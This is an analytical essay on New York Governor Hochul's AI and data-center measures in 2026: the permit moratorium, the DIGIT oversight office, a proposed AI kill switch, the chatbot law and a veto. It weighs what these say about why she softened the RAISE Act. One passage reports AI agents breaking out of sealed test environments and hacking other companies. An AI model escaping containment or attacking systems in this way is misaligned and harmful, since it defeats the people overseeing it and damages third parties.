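In the eleven months after she signed the RAISE Act, Hochul paused state permits for the largest data centers, signed a law on chatbots for children, and said New York might need a way to shut down a dangerous AI model. These steps are some evidence against the view that she weakened the Act to please the technology industry or protect investment. The evidence is limited because most of the steps did not regulate how companies develop frontier models, and much had happened since December that could have changed her mind.

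### The pause on data centers

On 14 July 2026 Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which told the Department of Environmental Conservation to stop acting on permits for data centers able to use 50 megawatts of electricity or more. New York became the first state with a statewide pause, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). Hochul said the pause would last up to a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline and runs until another agency finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities.

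The order covers only discretionary permits, which officials can refuse on a project's merits, so it is narrower than the halt to construction that some reporters described. Davis Polk (2026), another law firm, explains that a project can go ahead if it needs only a registration or coverage under an existing general permit, and that local governments can still grant their own approvals. The order also exempts applications that the department had declared complete before 14 July, and data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain kinds of research.

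Hochul justified the data center moratorium by citing utility bills, water and noise, not catastrophic risk. "Progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill," she said, according to King (2026), in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*. The order adds that ordinary New Yorkers should not pay for grid upgrades that large users need. By May 2026, data center developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of new demand to the state's grid, though they may never build much of it. That is about 18 times the 657 megawatts that Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* gives for all the data centers operating in the New York–New Jersey market at the end of 2025.

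The order was a change of position for Hochul, who had suggested in June leaving such decisions to local governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *New York on track to pass yearlong data center ban*. The order also separated her from other Democratic governors. Janet Mills of Maine had vetoed a statewide moratorium in April, and The New York Times' *New York Enacts Nation’s First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) lists Newsom and Michigan's Gretchen Whitmer among those who had sided with the industry. Hochul went further by backing legislation to end data centers' tax subsidies.

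### The bill on her desk

The Legislature had already passed a stricter measure, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on 4 June. TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers* reports a Senate vote of 43 to 17. The bill would place a one-year pause on permits for data centers using 20 megawatts or more. Its lasting rules include separate electricity and water rates for large data centers and labor protections, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Data centers above one megawatt would have to meet efficiency standards and run almost entirely on renewable energy by 2050.

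Hochul neither signed nor vetoed the data-center bill that summer. Her officials told The New York Times that an order was faster and that she would keep reviewing the bill with its sponsors. Newsday reported that legislators toured possible sites to build support for it. In October, Gonzalez (2026), the bill's Senate sponsor, used *New York still needs more AI regulation* to urge Hochul to sign both that bill and one on chatbots. Hochul signed the chatbot bill two weeks later. The data-center bill was still waiting after her re-election, when *Gov Hochul* (2026), from the climate coalition NY Renews, asked supporters to lobby her.

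As with the RAISE Act, the Legislature passed a strict measure and Hochul wrote a milder one with a threshold that spared more companies. Eric Wood of the New York Public Interest Research Group told Inside Climate News that her order was "halfway between the billion-dollar tech industry and her constituents". An executive order also gives her more control than a statute, because she can withdraw it without the Legislature's approval.

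Hochul rewrites many bills that have nothing to do with AI. *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (Kinniburgh, 2025) reports that she vetoed or negotiated amendments to 228 bills that year, or 27% of the total, and calls her more aggressive in this than any recent predecessor. Her demand for changes to the RAISE Act therefore needs no special explanation, but her choice of what to remove from it does.

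### DIGIT and the kill switch

On 21 September, Hochul appeared in Manhattan with Bores, Gounardes and Attorney General James to announce the first full-time employee of DIGIT, the office that administers the RAISE Act. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) identifies him as Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had led compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake. He became deputy director a little over three months before the Act was due to take effect. Staff elsewhere in the Department of Financial Services were already preparing for it, and more full-time employees were to follow, according to *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (WRFA, 2026).

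Large frontier developers could begin registering in November. From 1 January 2027 they must file a disclosure statement at least every other year and pay fees toward the office's costs. The law also requires a channel for members of the public to report suspected safety incidents, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

These duties all came from the December 2025 deal, so in September Hochul was carrying out a compromise she had already made. She was also taking credit for an oversight office and a 72-hour reporting deadline that the sponsors had won from her after the redline.

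Hochul's new idea was for the state to look into a "kill switch", a way for a company or the government to turn off an AI model in an emergency. Newsom had recently proposed something similar. In Congress, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had a bill that would require developers to keep "the technical ability to throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" their systems, Spangler reports.

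A kill switch would not replace the deployment prohibition that Hochul had removed, because it would limit the damage from a dangerous model already in use instead of keeping the model off the market. It would do little about an open model that others had already downloaded. Lawmakers would also have to decide who could order a shutdown and on what evidence. If they wrote only that the danger must be "unreasonable", Hochul would face the same vagueness problem that industry lobbyists had raised about the June bill. By then she had offered the kill switch only as an idea to explore and had not proposed a text.

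She was much firmer about Washington, calling Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions". A White House official replied that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would damage American innovation.

Gounardes and Assembly member Jordan Wright have proposed a more concrete plan, the RAISE Act 2.0, which would create state-licensed safety examiners and require companies to report every quarter on how far they have automated AI research. It would also let regulators restrict some uses of computing power when the risks were serious. According to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*, fines could reach $1 million a day for a first violation. A company that broke the law for ten days could therefore owe $10 million, the June bill's maximum for a first violation. The bill was still in a Senate committee in early November. Hochul has promised to look for ways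 to build on the RAISE Act, but she is not known to have endorsed this bill.

### Chatbots, warnings and a research center

On 28 October, six days before the election, Hochul signed the chatbot law sponsored by Gonzalez and Bores. The law bans companion chatbots from encouraging suicide, self-harm or disordered eating in users under 18. It also targets chatbots that pretend to be human, form emotional relationships with minors or discourage them from asking trusted adults for help. The attorney general can sue companies that violate it.

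The parents who wrote to Hochul in December 2025 had wanted this kind of protection. But the law is weak evidence that her views had changed. For years she had been restricting what technology companies could offer children, notably through the SAFE for Kids Act, which limits addictive social media feeds.

She had also proposed new AI rules before the summer. In her January budget she asked for identifying data on AI-generated content, including political deepfakes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Pushes Tags on AI Content, No Political Deepfakes in NY* (2026).

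After her re-election, Hochul announced a state center to study AI safety. Its researchers will examine whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them and whether they can produce dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). Their findings could help DIGIT decide what to ask of developers, but the announcement itself places no duty on companies.

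Later in November she vetoed a bill that would have required generative AI systems to warn users that their answers might be wrong, *Full list* reports (Clark, 2026). The trade association CCIA (2026) had asked her to veto what appears to be the same bill, complaining that it lacked clear definitions. The veto shows that she was still willing to reject an AI bill the industry disliked, even after the election. But it was one of 21 vetoes in a batch of 61 bills, and a warning label would have done little about the dangers the RAISE Act addresses.

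The table separates these measures by whom they bind and how far they have got.

| Measure | Who would have to comply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act registration, safety frameworks and incident reports | Frontier developers | Enacted, on terms agreed in December 2025 |
| Kill switch | Probably frontier developers | An idea to explore |
| RAISE Act 2.0 | Major AI developers | In committee in early November |
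| Pause on permits | Data centers of 50 megawatts or more | In force since July |
| Responsible Data Center Development Act | Data centers of 20 megawatts or more, with some rules for smaller ones | Passed; unsigned just after the election |
| Chatbot law | Companies offering companion chatbots to minors | Signed in October |
| Labels on AI content | AI content providers and large platforms | Proposed in January |
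| Warnings about wrong answers | Operators of generative AI systems | Vetoed in November |
| Research center | Nobody | Announced in November |

Hochul's language about frontier AI changed much more in 2026 than the rules did. She added no catastrophic-risk duties for frontier developers beyond those she had accepted in December 2025. Some of these companies must follow the chatbot law, and the pause may make it harder for them to find computing power in New York.

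### What had changed since December

By the summer, data centers had become a serious political problem. In a Gallup poll published in May, nearly three quarters of Americans opposed having one built in their area, including more than 60% of Republicans. Democrats in Albany acknowledged they needed to answer voters' concerns before November, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction* (2026). Blakeman was attacking Hochul over utility costs, and the pause gave her a response. It also lost her some support. Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, said a moratorium "kills good-paying union jobs".

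The dangers of frontier models had also become easier to explain. Spangler reports that before the September announcement, AI agents had broken out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. Anthropic had also found and blocked people trying to use its models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons. In early September, executives of several major AI companies called for the whole industry to slow down.

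That last change mattered politically. In December 2025, a governor who demanded strict rules could expect the industry's allies to accuse her of driving away jobs. Nine months later, Hochul could cite the industry's own leaders in her support. She said that the people building the most powerful systems were "sounding the alarm" and that Trump was not responding.

### What each explanation would have predicted

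The main explanations for the 2025 rewrite lead to somewhat different expectations for 2026.

| Explanation | What it predicts for 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformity with California | No new duties for frontier developers unless other states move too | No new duties; she raised a kill switch after Newsom had |
| Economic growth | Few restrictions on AI investment | She paused the largest data centers, but exempted those for manufacturing and research |
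| Donors | Decisions that suit technology donors | Technology groups criticized the pause; one of them got the veto it had requested |
| Fear of industry spending | Caution until the election, stricter policy after it | The pause, the kill-switch remarks and the chatbot law all came before it, the veto after |
| National positioning | Attacks on Trump, and policies popular with Democrats | She attacked Trump and followed Newsom on the kill switch, but broke with him on data centers |

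The uniformity explanation fits what happened on frontier models, but this was an easy test because RAISE Act 2.0 never left the Legislature, so Hochul did not have to choose between a stricter law and California's. A developer that sells one model nationwide may have to satisfy every state's rules, whereas a data center in Genesee County needs permits only from New York. Hochul could therefore consistently want uniform rules for models while setting New York's own rules for data centers, which makes the data-center pause weaker evidence against uniformity than it seems.

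Concern for economic growth explains the data center pause less well. Bisnow's *Data Center Moratorium On Gov. Hochul's Desk Puts Dozens Of Projects* says that her own investments in chips and AI research had attracted data center developers to New York. Still, a governor who cared about growth might have paused data centers to protect other projects. Factories such as Micron's also need a great deal of electricity, and 51 large projects, including advanced manufacturing, were seeking to connect to the grid by 2030. That Hochul reasoned this way is only a guess. She was also giving up less than some governors would have, because the New York–New Jersey data center market is tiny next to Virginia's, which had more than 11,000 megawatts in operation.

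The simple versions of the donor and fear explanations also fit poorly. A governor frightened enough to rewrite a bill in December would presumably hesitate to impose the country's first statewide pause on data centers less than four months before an election. But she might no longer have been afraid by July, when a supporter of both the RAISE Act and a data-center pause had beaten Bores in his primary and Hochul was well ahead of Blakeman. The donor explanation could also still hold, because investors in AI models may care less about permits in upstate New York than about fines on the companies they own.

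National positioning fits most of the record, but only because it is such a flexible explanation. Copying Newsom's law and defying him on data centers could both count as good positioning, so neither is much evidence for or against it.

### An about-face or a steady pace

*Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026), in the New York City news site Hell Gate, called the September announcement "a significant about-face". There is a good case for this, since Hochul had removed the deployment prohibition and nine months later was considering ways to turn dangerous models off. But Edwards slightly overstates how weak the law had become by writing that companies now need only provide a warning in their safety plans. The attorney general can still seek fines if a large developer breaks its own framework.

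The opposing reading is that Hochul always favored regulation but wanted to move in step with other states. She had complained about differing state rules as early as September 2025. She proposed labels for AI content a month after signing the RAISE Act, before the summer's incidents, and she raised the idea of a kill switch only after Newsom had. Bloomberg Government noted her habit of steering between progressives and business, so a mixed record in 2026 is roughly what one would expect.

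This reading doesn't fit Hochul's data center policy well, because she acted before any other state, although no shared standard was at stake there. It explains the frontier measures better than Edwards's reading does, because the enacted duties remained as the December deal had set them. Edwards is right that Hochul's tone changed. In December 2025 her office introduced the Act by praising AI's benefits, and by the following September she was talking about progress "at our own peril".

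### Inferring an earlier motive from later conduct

Later conduct helps to identify an earlier motive only if people with different motives would then have acted differently. Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that Hochul rewrote the bill because she sincerely wanted uniformity or because she feared industry spending. Suppose also that, after the rogue agents and the executives' warnings, a sincere governor had a 70% chance of suggesting a kill switch and a fearful one had a 60% chance. Learning that Hochul suggested one should raise that person's estimate that she was sincere only from 50% to about 54%. These percentages are invented, but the two chances were probably close, because suggesting a kill switch carried little political risk by September.

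The same motive can also lead to opposite decisions when circumstances change. A governor who cared only about re-election might have softened the RAISE Act in December, when few voters were following it, and paused data centers in July, when many were angry about their electricity bills. One who cared only about safety might have accepted a weak law at first and asked for stricter rules once AI agents started hacking companies.

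DIGIT's power to write rules is a harder test of Hochul's willingness to depart from California's standard, because from 2027 her administration can require more of frontier developers than California does, without waiting for the Legislature. If it does, that will be good evidence that she is willing now, but much weaker evidence about whether she was willing in December 2025, before the incidents and the election that may have changed her position.
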